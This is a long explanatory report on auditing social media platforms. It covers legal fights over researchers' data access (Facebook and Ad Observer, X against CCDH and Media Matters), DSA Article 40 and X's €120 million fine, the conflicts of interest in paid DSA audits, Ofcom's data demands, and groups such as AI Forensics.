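In 2020, researchers at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political advertisements volunteers saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why each one was shown. They published the results in a database called the Ad Observatory. Facebook's own public archive of political advertisements didn't show how advertisers had targeted them.

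That October, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that the team stop and delete its data, but the team continued. In August 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of several people connected with the project, including its leaders, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who also lost access to CrowdTangle and the advertising archive's data.

Facebook cited privacy, saying the extension collected information about people who hadn't agreed to take part. It also pointed to its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which required it to protect users' data. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names appear on the advertisements. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and found no sign that it collected posts by volunteers' friends. Two days after the closures, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that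 the settlement didn't prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook could still close the accounts under its own terms, but it could no longer say that the settlement required it to.

AlgorithmWatch, the group behind the German search audit of 2017, started an Instagram project in March 2020. About 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that recorded which posts appeared in their feeds, and the first results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its ban on automated collection, and that it broke European data protection law because the feeds contained other people's posts. AlgorithmWatch said it deleted such data on arrival, but it took Facebook's message as a threat of legal action. It ended the project that July and deleted the data it had collected. Facebook denied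 threatening to sue.

Neither dispute reached a judge, so nobody knows whether a court would have found either extension unlawful. Facebook closed the Ad Observer researchers' accounts, but that couldn't remove the extension from volunteers' browsers. The warning to AlgorithmWatch worked better, because the small non-profit couldn't afford to test its case in court.

### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

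X went further and in 2023 sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had said in published reports that hate speech and misinformation flourished on the platform. The case, brought in California, included claims for breach of contract and under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, as Nayar explains in an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

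X complained that CCDH had scraped posts, which X's terms forbid. It also objected to CCDH's use of Brandwatch, a commercial tool for analysing posts, which X said had given the group unauthorised access to data that wasn't public. WUFT (2024), a Florida broadcaster, reported that much of the argument at a February 2024 hearing was about what counts as scraping. X's lawyer said that the case concerned security as well as lost advertising, and that researchers couldn't decide for everyone when a good cause justified collecting users' data. According to Courthouse News, Judge Charles Breyer replied that X hadn't mentioned security when it estimated its losses. He added that X would have to prove that CCDH could have foreseen the loss of advertising when it agreed to the terms.

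Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He concluded that it was "about punishing" speech, as Law & Crime reported. He relied partly on California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets judges throw out weak claims early when they target speech on public issues. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuits against public participation".

X appealed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), EFF and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, supported CCDH in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024). They had also backed it in the lower court, where, according to the Knight Institute, they argued that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to recover money for reputational damage. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that when the appeal was heard in autumn 2026, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another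 doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. The appeal appears to be pending.

Even a complete victory for CCDH might not establish a right to scrape. X asked for the advertising revenue it lost after people read the reports, which made it easy to treat the case as an attack on speech. A court would face a harder question if a platform asked only for an order to stop the scraping, or for the cost of dealing with it.

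### X against Media Matters

Media Matters for America, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported in November 2023 that X had placed advertisements for major brands next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued for disparagement, which means making false statements that damage a business. Media Matters' method resembled a sock puppet audit. According to X's complaint, Media Matters used an account that followed only extremists and large advertisers, and refreshed the feed until the two appeared together. X accepted that the pairings had appeared but said that almost nobody else had seen them.

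Media Matters had evidence that X's system could produce such pairings, but a few screenshots from one account can't show how often it does. Many companies stopped advertising after the report, and X says that readers were misled about the frequency. It is much harder for a company to make that claim against an auditor who publishes how the accounts were set up and how many pages they loaded before finding a problem.

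The California and Texas cases have gone very differently. In August 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas refused to dismiss the suit, although neither X nor Media Matters was based there (Fortune, 2024). Federal courts in Texas don't apply that state's anti-SLAPP law, so Media Matters couldn't use the shortcut that had helped CCDH. In May 2025, O'Connor refused to move the case to California, according to a timeline in Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*. Two months later, the regional appeals court told him to reconsider because he hadn't analysed the request properly (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid*, 2025). The case was still in Texas in April 2026, when a judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*,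 2026).

X and its subsidiaries also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters asked a California court to stop the foreign cases because X's terms send disputes to courts in San Francisco. The court agreed in 2025, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban that December in *Media Matters for America v. X Corp*. It ruled that Media Matters had given up the right to rely on the clause by fighting the Irish case for more than a year before mentioning it. The judges didn't consider whether the report was accurate or whether the lawsuits were abusive.

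Government agencies also pursued Media Matters. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations, and in May 2025 the FTC demanded documents about the group's newsgathering, finances and much else. Federal judges in Washington provisionally blocked all three as probable retaliation for speech. The FTC appealed but withdrew its demand after the hearing, and the court dismissed the appeal in May 2026. The ACLU supported Media Matters in the case, so its account isn't neutral, but the court orders are a matter of record.

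Media Matters has won important rulings but has spent years defending one report. It laid off staff in 2024 and blamed the legal attacks. The prospect of such costs can deter other auditors even if X loses.

### What US law leaves open

For years, the law US auditors worried about most was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". If a website's terms decided who was authorised, a researcher might commit a crime by opening a fake account on a site that bans fake accounts.

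Christian Sandvig and several other researchers challenged the law in 2016. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to create fake employers and job seekers to test recruitment websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates ruled that breaking a website's terms of service isn't by itself a crime under the part of the law at issue. Since the planned research wouldn't be a crime, he dismissed the case.

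The researchers got the reassurance they wanted, but the ruling was narrow. Bates didn't decide whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government, gives anyone a right to audit a website. He didn't rule on lawsuits for breach of contract, and as a trial judge he couldn't bind other courts. The ruling also doesn't protect a researcher who gets past a real barrier, for example by using someone else's password.

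The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of a police officer who had looked up a number plate for money. It held that people break the law if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not if they merely misuse access they already have. It did not decide whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a site's terms, and gave fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental sites as an example. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration can change it.

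In the US, contract law is now a larger risk to outside auditors than hacking law. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit found that hiQ, a data company, probably hadn't broken the hacking law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. Although hiQ was a business, researchers could face similar claims because US contract law has no general exception for research.

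The legal risk depends on the audit's design. Researchers who collect public pages with a program that doesn't log in may never have agreed to any terms, and in 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms didn't forbid such scraping. A volunteer who installs a recording extension has an account and may be breaking its terms. Researchers who run sock puppets usually accept the terms and then break them by giving false details. Sock puppets are therefore the accounts most exposed to a legal claim, and they are also the ones auditors most need for testing personalisation.

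A safe harbour would reduce this risk by protecting researchers from liability if they follow certain rules. In 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to add one to its terms, covering journalists and researchers who study the platform in the public interest and protect users' privacy, but Facebook didn't adopt it. Congress could also create one by law. Early versions of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have protected researchers who automatically collect public information and follow privacy safeguards. Boutopoulou notes that senators from both parties have reintroduced the bill, which Congress has never passed.

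A safe harbour of this kind would stop a platform from winning damages, but not necessarily from closing the researchers' accounts or blocking their software, which is how most audits fail. To prevent that, a law would also have to restrict what platforms may do to approved researchers.

### Two routes under the Digital Services Act

In European law, by contrast, Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. It has separate routes for public and internal data.

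| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Internal data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts and their view counts | Exposure logs, results of A/B tests |
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers at a research organisation |
| Who decides on an application | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is based |
| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |

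Applicants on either route must be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need. The independence requirement seems to exclude most for-profit newsrooms. Applicants for internal data must also promise to publish their results, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025), which introduced the detailed rules.

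A Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, decides whether a researcher gets access to internal data. Most of the large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator handles most requests. The coordinator in the researcher's own country can help check the application first. If the deciding coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must suggest another way to meet the researcher's need. The coordinator makes the final decision, so the platform can delay a request but can't veto it.

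The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for social media data. They had approved none by 16 September, according to Bruns's summary of a talk that Katrin Weller of GESIS gave at a conference that day. Nobody appears to have announced an approval since.

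Weller described several rounds of questions before a coordinator considers approval. Applicants have to write a data management plan and a data protection assessment, meet international security standards and apply separately for each platform. They also have to show that they can't get the data another way. Because the catalogues platforms publish are superficial, applicants have to guess what data the company holds. Some of this caution is reasonable when a coordinator is about to order the release of private records for the first time. But an audit of an election feed is much less useful if the data arrive a year after the vote.

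The public-data route is quicker in principle because it doesn't need a coordinator, but the platform judges whether its critics qualify. Researchers can complain to regulators or sue. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, sued X in Germany for data about elections and had won by March 2026.

### The decision against X

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, X interpreted the eligibility rules too strictly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and used its terms to ban them from collecting data independently.

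The last finding matters most for output audits because it means a platform can break the DSA by enforcing an ordinary scraping ban against eligible researchers. The Commission's reasoning became widely known after Republicans on a US House committee released the decision as evidence of censorship. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission also held that platforms may not use prices to keep researchers out or refuse them because of where they work or live. It rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk", which had let the company turn down projects as irrelevant.

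In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) writes that no applicant on a tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms got direct access from X. X refused some and sent others a series of stock questions, each asking for more information. Researchers chose to send in these exchanges, so the tracker may overstate the failure rate, but these results are hard to reconcile with a working application process.

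X's first proposals to fix this were inadequate, and it revised them. In July 2026, the Commission accepted a plan in which X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. The European Board for Digital Services, where the national coordinators sit, had objected in an opinion of 15 June. It called the changes partially adequate but found the plan as a whole insufficient because of the arrangements for auditing those changes. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must take into account.

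X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan. It must then commission an outside audit of the changes, send the results to the Commission and follow any recommendations. Bekavac and Palmieri worry that the auditor may check only whether X has an application form and new terms. They propose comparing the data X supplies with what users see, as Bekavac and Mayer did for Instagram and TikTok. This would be a better test because X's promise about the volume of data is so vague.

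X has agreed that its terms won't forbid eligible researchers to scrape, but this doesn't give them a right to do it. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X could still block the researchers' software. The published commitment also doesn't mention fake accounts, so a team that needs them to test the "For You" feed can't be sure it is protected.

The word "public" raises a related problem. Everyone agrees that a post anyone can open is public, but an auditor of a feed also wants to know which posts the platform chose for a 16-year-old's account and in what order, and that selection is shown only to that account. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that publicly accessible data should include all content that a platform recommends to users, along with everything it sends to their devices. The DSA doesn't define the term, and Meta has changed its own definition three times since it launched its research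 API.

X has challenged the fine in the EU's courts, and the Coalition for Independent Technology Research has asked to take part. Samuel suspects that X offered the plan mainly to avoid daily penalties while it waits for a ruling. If X wins on researcher access, the Commission will lose its main precedent for using the DSA against scraping bans.

### Meta and TikTok

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had broken the same duty by failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Before the Commission makes a final decision, each company can reply and offer commitments. The Commission can accept those commitments, drop the case or fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

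Part of Meta's case ended on 30 November 2026, when the Commission made Meta's promises on two other findings from October 2025 legally binding. Those findings concerned how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram users should be able to reach the reporting form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* doesn't mention researchers, so the finding on their access seems to remain open more than a year after the Commission announced it. The Commission has announced no further step on its access finding against TikTok.

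The Chinese shopping site AliExpress settled its case by making commitments, so X is still the only platform the Commission has fined over researchers' access.

### The case for keeping researchers out

Privacy is the platforms' best argument, because a researcher was at the centre of the best-known misuse of Facebook data. In the mid-2010s, an academic at Cambridge University used a personality quiz to collect data on its takers and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and the scandal led to the FTC settlement that Facebook later cited against Ad Observer. European regulators also expect platforms to prevent scraping. In 2022, the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €265 million after outsiders scraped the details of about 533 million Facebook users.

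Platforms can also argue that they can't easily tell a good scraper from a bad one, since both arrive as automated traffic and may use fake accounts. Once data leave the company, it can't ensure that researchers store them safely or delete what users delete. According to Bruns's report of Weller's talk, when the EU was drafting its rules for internal data, platforms argued that researchers would be careless and should be held accountable for mistakes.

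Researchers reply that the same companies sell such data. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that X can't call public posts too sensitive for vetted academics while selling them to anyone who pays $5,000 a month. This is a strong argument against a blanket refusal, but it shows only that X is inconsistent, since selling people's posts to marketing firms may itself be bad for privacy.

The objection is weaker still because the quiz and the 2022 fine concerned personal profiles and phone numbers, whereas Ad Observer copied paid political advertisements. Many audits don't need names. For example, a team measuring how often TikTok recommends diet videos to teenagers can drop the creators' identities once it has classified the videos. Studies of who spreads false claims are harder to anonymize, because researchers may need to know which accounts belong to the same person. Bekavac and Palmieri accept that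 some research would be impossible with anonymous data and that safeguards for such research still need to be worked out.

Security justifies some limits on the speed and volume of automated collection, but a total ban goes much further. Vetting auditors is a more precise remedy, though for those who use sock puppets, it brings back the risk that the platform will give their accounts special treatment.

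### The auditor's own duties

An auditor who isn't bound by the platform's terms still has to obey the GDPR, usually as a data controller. This applies to a university that runs a panel of volunteers and to a team whose sock puppets record posts by real people.

A controller needs a legal basis for using the data. Volunteers can consent to the collection of their own browsing data, but they can't consent for friends whose posts appear in the feed. For those people, a university may be able to rely on its public task, and a campaign group on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the interests of the people recorded. The law is stricter about data that reveal political opinions, religion, health or sexuality, and an audit of political content collects a lot of such data. To use them, the auditor needs a further justification, such as explicit consent, a specific research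 provision in EU or national law, or the fact that people clearly made the information public themselves.

The auditor also has to collect no more data than the study needs, keep it secure and, if the risks are high, assess them before starting. People are normally entitled to know that someone is processing their data, unless telling them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as it would for the people who wrote 200,000 posts. The Markup's early deletion of most of what it collected would meet several of these duties, although its panel was American.

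European regulators have done little to clarify how these rules apply to audits. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national privacy authorities, adopted final guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR on 17 September 2026. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) has chapters on recommender systems, advertising, minors and risk assessment, but none on researchers' access under Article 40. Auditors and platforms therefore still have to work out for themselves how much personal data a systemic-risk study can justify.

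The guidelines do give auditors something to test. Under the DSA, very large platforms must offer a version of their feed that isn't based on profiling. The EDPB says platforms should present the options equally, shouldn't nudge people towards the profiled one, and should stop collecting data to profile a user who has turned profiling off. An outsider can check the first two by looking at the menus. Sock puppets can show whether an account's behaviour still changes its feed after profiling is turned off. Even if it doesn't, the platform may still be collecting the data without using it in the feed.

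### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the DSA became law and has no equivalent right of access in operation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to create one for research into online safety, but ministers still have to make the detailed rules.

A taskforce of academics, regulators and campaigners spent a year on what those rules should look like. Its *Final report*, published on 9 September 2026, recommends developing three routes together (summarised in Gardener, 2026). One is scraping in the public interest, for which the taskforce wants clearer guidance from regulators. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, adds that a legal safe harbour could follow. Another is data donation, where common procedures would replace the current patchwork and people could eventually share a continuous stream of data instead of an old file.

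The third and largest proposal is an independent body, set up by law, that would approve researchers, obtain data from the platforms and provide secure access to it. It could negotiate for all researchers and develop more expertise than a single university. Its independence from both the government and the platforms would matter a great deal, because it would decide who gets access. Boutopoulou concedes that creating it will take time, because nobody has settled its funding, its technical design or its relationship with the companies.

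For now, British auditors depend on platforms' goodwill, on volunteers and on scraping of unclear legality. A copyright exception allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for non-commercial computer analysis, even if a contract forbids it. But the exception doesn't settle whether a researcher whose account breaks the platform's terms has lawful access, and it doesn't override data protection law.

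British researchers can also apply under the DSA, which doesn't require them to be based in the EU, but they would have to study risks in the EU. A team in Manchester could use the law to request TikTok's internal data on teenagers in Dublin, but not on teenagers in Manchester.

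## Who should do the auditing: paid firms, public agencies or independent groups?

The EU already uses all three. Under the DSA, very large platforms pay a firm to audit them every year, the European Commission and national regulators can demand internal records, and independent groups test what the services show people.

| | Paid firm | Public agency | Independent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal documents, code and staff | Whatever the law lets it demand, sometimes including live tests | Mostly outputs and public data |
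| Main skill | Checking documents and internal controls | Law, plus small teams of data scientists | Testing live services |
| Who chooses the auditor | The platform | Lawmakers and ministers | The group chooses its own targets |
| Funding | The platform | Taxes or fees charged to the industry | Foundations and research grants |
| Power to compel | A right to the platform's cooperation, but no power to order changes | Orders and fines | None |

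### What a paid audit involves

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the platform hires and pays the auditor and has to provide access to its data and premises. The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. Unless the overall opinion is "positive", the auditor recommends changes. The platform can reject a recommendation, but it has to explain why and say what it will do instead.

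Several rules protect the auditor's independence. Under the law, as given in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, auditors can't charge fees that depend on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. They must also agree not to sell the platform related services for 12 months after the audit. While the law was still a draft, the Counter Extremism Project (2021), a non-profit, asked for auditing to be kept separate from consulting, because a firm might approve a client's conduct to protect a consulting contract.

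The main conflict of interest remains, because the platform chooses the firm, pays it and can replace it the next year. The European Commission's detailed rules define the auditor as an organisation that the platform "has contracted".

The first auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past financial accounts. It allows two levels of assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor reports only that they found nothing to suggest a serious problem. DSA audits aim for reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute and requires enough evidence to conclude that the company complied in all important respects. *Beyond the Checkbox* lists the standard's main techniques: inspecting records or code, watching staff carry out a procedure, questioning people, confirming facts with outsiders, and repeating a procedure independently.

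These techniques suit systems like payroll, where an approval step that works today will probably work tomorrow. A recommender system keeps learning from new data, so a check in May is weak evidence about June. But the standard doesn't rule out better tests. An auditor could repeat a procedure with hundreds of accounts over several weeks, which would amount to an output audit.

### One duty, several tests

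*Beyond the Checkbox* comes from KInIT, the Bratislava institute that audited TikTok's advertising. The paper compares the first paid audits of four platforms, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its rival KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed selects items | Compared recommendations before and after changing the setting | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence for the whole period |
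| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Reported that YouTube told minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated; Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, so left TikTok's age checks unexamined |
| Don't target advertisements using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested whether the software blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

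EY used different tests for YouTube and Meta, so differences between audit firms don't fully explain the variation. The different tests make the results hard to compare. A reader can't tell whether YouTube gives people more control than Facebook does, because EY checked the effect of the setting on one platform and only its presence on the other. The tests for sensitive data also leave an obvious gap, since an advertiser could use viewing habits to reach people with an illness without using a forbidden word.

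KPMG's candour seems to have counted against TikTok, which received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence. YouTube received positive conclusions for claims without published figures. However, the KInIT researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may contain the missing details.

Auditors can also find themselves checking a platform against unreliable information that the platform itself supplied. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites an earlier study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

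KInIT's researchers want auditors to add sock puppet tests like their own comparison of the advertisements TikTok showed to minors and adults. The researchers would conclude that a platform profiles minors if it didn't show them significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults. That rule needs changing, because a test with too few accounts will often find no significant difference even when the platform complies.

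### Who interprets the law

Holznagel argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that auditors can't assess compliance without deciding what the law requires. Yet Meta and EY agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. EY audited Facebook against the wording of the DSA and, where available, Meta's own definitions.

Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't remember when a user chose a feed without profiling, but EY didn't mention the problem. In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to save users' choice, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom.

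EY also stated that it gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. These audits therefore reveal little about how the feeds behave, although the auditors had far better access than any outsider.

The reports did reveal some of the companies' internal standards. Facebook, for instance, interprets "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. Its penalties for frequently posting illegal content begin after seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Regulators can now dispute these definitions, which the companies had kept private.

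### What happened after a critical audit of X

When the Commission is already investigating whether a platform has breached a duty, most auditors give no conclusion on that duty. Their industry coalition recommends this, arguing that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits it. EY skipped 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, including the main duties on systemic risk.

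FTI Consulting audited X in 2024 and found basic gaps in how X had assessed the risks from its recommender system, content moderation and advertising. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on the systemic-risk duties. X refused to carry out the related recommendations, saying that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry coalition.

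BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on the ten provisions under investigation. BDO says that these gaps made its overall opinion negative, and that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments". X published the report in late November. On 5 December, the European Commission fined X over its misleading "verified" badges, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers, all covered by provisions on which BDO had given no conclusion.

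X may not have dropped FTI for being critical. Companies change auditors for many reasons, and AliExpress also did so that year. But the rules let a platform replace its auditor with one it can expect to be less critical. Researchers call this kind of dependence on the audited company "audit capture". Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate while neglecting their responsibilities.

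Audit results improved across the industry in the second round. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 services, the share of negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, and negative conclusions on recommender systems disappeared. Some platforms probably improved, but the comparison can't separate better conduct from gentler auditing. Four of the services were also new to the process, and X's new auditor gave it only positive conclusions, some with comments. KPMG itself carried out some of the audits it compared.

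*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub's auditor, FTI, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected the argument. The case shows that an auditor can criticize a client and still keep it, but can't make it change.

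Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. This gives auditors a firmer standard than a company's own definition of safety, but they still lack an equivalent for many other systemic risks.

### What public agencies can inspect

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms itself. It can order a company to explain its algorithms, hand over documents and open its databases, and it can fine companies that refuse. In January 2025, it demanded internal documents about X's recommender system and told X to keep records of future changes.

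Much of the technical expertise comes from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which the Commission opened in 2023 within its research service. ECAT's staff assess platforms' risk reports and help test their systems for investigations. They also publish research on auditing methods, but their findings about particular companies usually go into the Commission's confidential case files.

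The Commission has also kept platforms' own documents from the public. In May 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, confirmed that the Commission's refusal to release a report on X's compliance was maladministration. X had published a censored version. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Ombudsman objected to the Commission's general presumption that such documents should stay secret. Investigators sometimes need secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from checking their work.

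The French government set up PEReN, a centre of expertise on digital regulation, in 2020. Its data scientists write software and analyse data for ministries and regulators, including the competition and data protection authorities. PEReN can't fine anyone, but since 2021 French law has let it automatically collect publicly available data from platforms for research, and platforms can't use their terms of service to stop it. Independent researchers in most countries lack this protection. PEReN also publishes studies for a general audience, including one in 2022 on checking children's ages online without identifying them.

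### The ruling on Ofcom's data demands

In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Section 100 of the Act lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for its online safety work. Ofcom can also require a company to run a test of its systems and let Ofcom's staff watch the results remotely.

In February 2026, Ofcom used this power to demand data from Meta, TikTok and X on posts removed or made less visible, users exposed to harmful content, and appeals against moderation decisions. The companies took Ofcom to court. X called its demand the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and said that complying would cost millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

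The High Court ruled for Ofcom on 30 October 2026. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains two of the main arguments. The Act has separate rules on the reports that companies must publish, which cover less information and couldn't have taken effect before June 2026. The companies said Ofcom was using its general power to get around those limits. The judges agreed that a public body mustn't do that, but found that the two powers serve different purposes, since the reporting rules make information public and the general power gives Ofcom information for its own work.

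TikTok also argued that Ofcom had decided by late 2024 to build an in-house database and had looked for a legal justification afterwards. The court accepted that Ofcom may have wanted the data all along. But wanting it didn't mean Ofcom had closed its mind, and it had consulted the companies before deciding.

The ruling gives Ofcom, the regulator, access to figures on exposure that outside auditors can only estimate. The public may never see them, because the judges said Ofcom might not be legally able to publish them. Ofcom will also need to check the figures, since a company that fails to recognise a video as harmful won't count the people who saw it.

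### How independent groups survive

Claudio Agosti, a privacy activist, founded Tracking Exposed in 2016 to build free software for examining platforms. The group combined scraping, sock puppets and data donation. Agosti (2023) recalls in *Tracking Exposed Evolution* that it relied mostly on volunteers for its first two years. Small grants from foundations and the cosmetics company Lush paid his bills but didn't allow long-term planning. In 2018, a large grant from the European Research Council let the group pay a team and plan 18 months ahead.

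The group was a pioneer and had some success. It trained about 250 researchers, and it found early on that few of the recommendations from YouTube's official API matched those users saw on screen. In one project, about 100 Reddit users followed the same sequence of steps on Pornhub so that researchers could study its recommendations.

The group's lawsuits went less well. It won funding for cases against two large platforms, but after two years neither case had produced a clear result. The platforms kept changing, so by the time the group's lawyers had documented one violation, another had replaced it.

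Tracking Exposed became AI Forensics in May 2023. The new group publishes its findings quickly instead of going to court. Like AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin non-profit behind the 2017 search audit, it depends mainly on grants. In 2023 the two groups jointly asked Microsoft's search chatbot about elections in Switzerland and two German states, and found factual errors in about a third of its answers.

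In a later investigation, published in April 2024, AI Forensics reported that pro-Russian propaganda ads on Meta's platforms had reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany. The group used Meta's public advertising archive, so it didn't need the company's permission. Less than two weeks later, the Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta over deceptive advertising and disinformation, among other issues. The Commission said it had relied partly on publicly available reports. AI Forensics' work fits that description, although the Commission had also been gathering its own evidence.

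The case shows how the two kinds of auditor can help each other. AI Forensics found the advertisements but couldn't make Meta explain why its checks had missed them, whereas the Commission can demand an answer.

A group that is independent of the platforms can still be biased. It may choose topics that its funders care about, and a striking result attracts more press coverage and perhaps more grants than a reassuring one. Nobody has to approve the group's methods before it publishes. Its claims therefore need the same checks as anyone else's, and those checks are easier if it releases its data and code.

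### Separating the auditor from the client

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues looked at how other industries handle these problems. They proposed accrediting auditors and creating a national board to oversee them. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. A similar board for platform audits could set minimum tests for recommender systems and repeat some of those tests itself.

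A stronger reform would take the choice of auditor away from the platform. All platforms would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and pay them from it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this idea on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in a study published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

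Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Feeds are also harder to recheck than smoke, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, while two auditors may disagree about what counts as a harmful video. Assigned auditors would therefore still need common standards.

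Meßmer and Degeling suggest that auditors turn each broad risk into a specific scenario, such as a young adult in a crisis whose feed shows too much self-harm content. Auditors would then choose measurements for that scenario and report them in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

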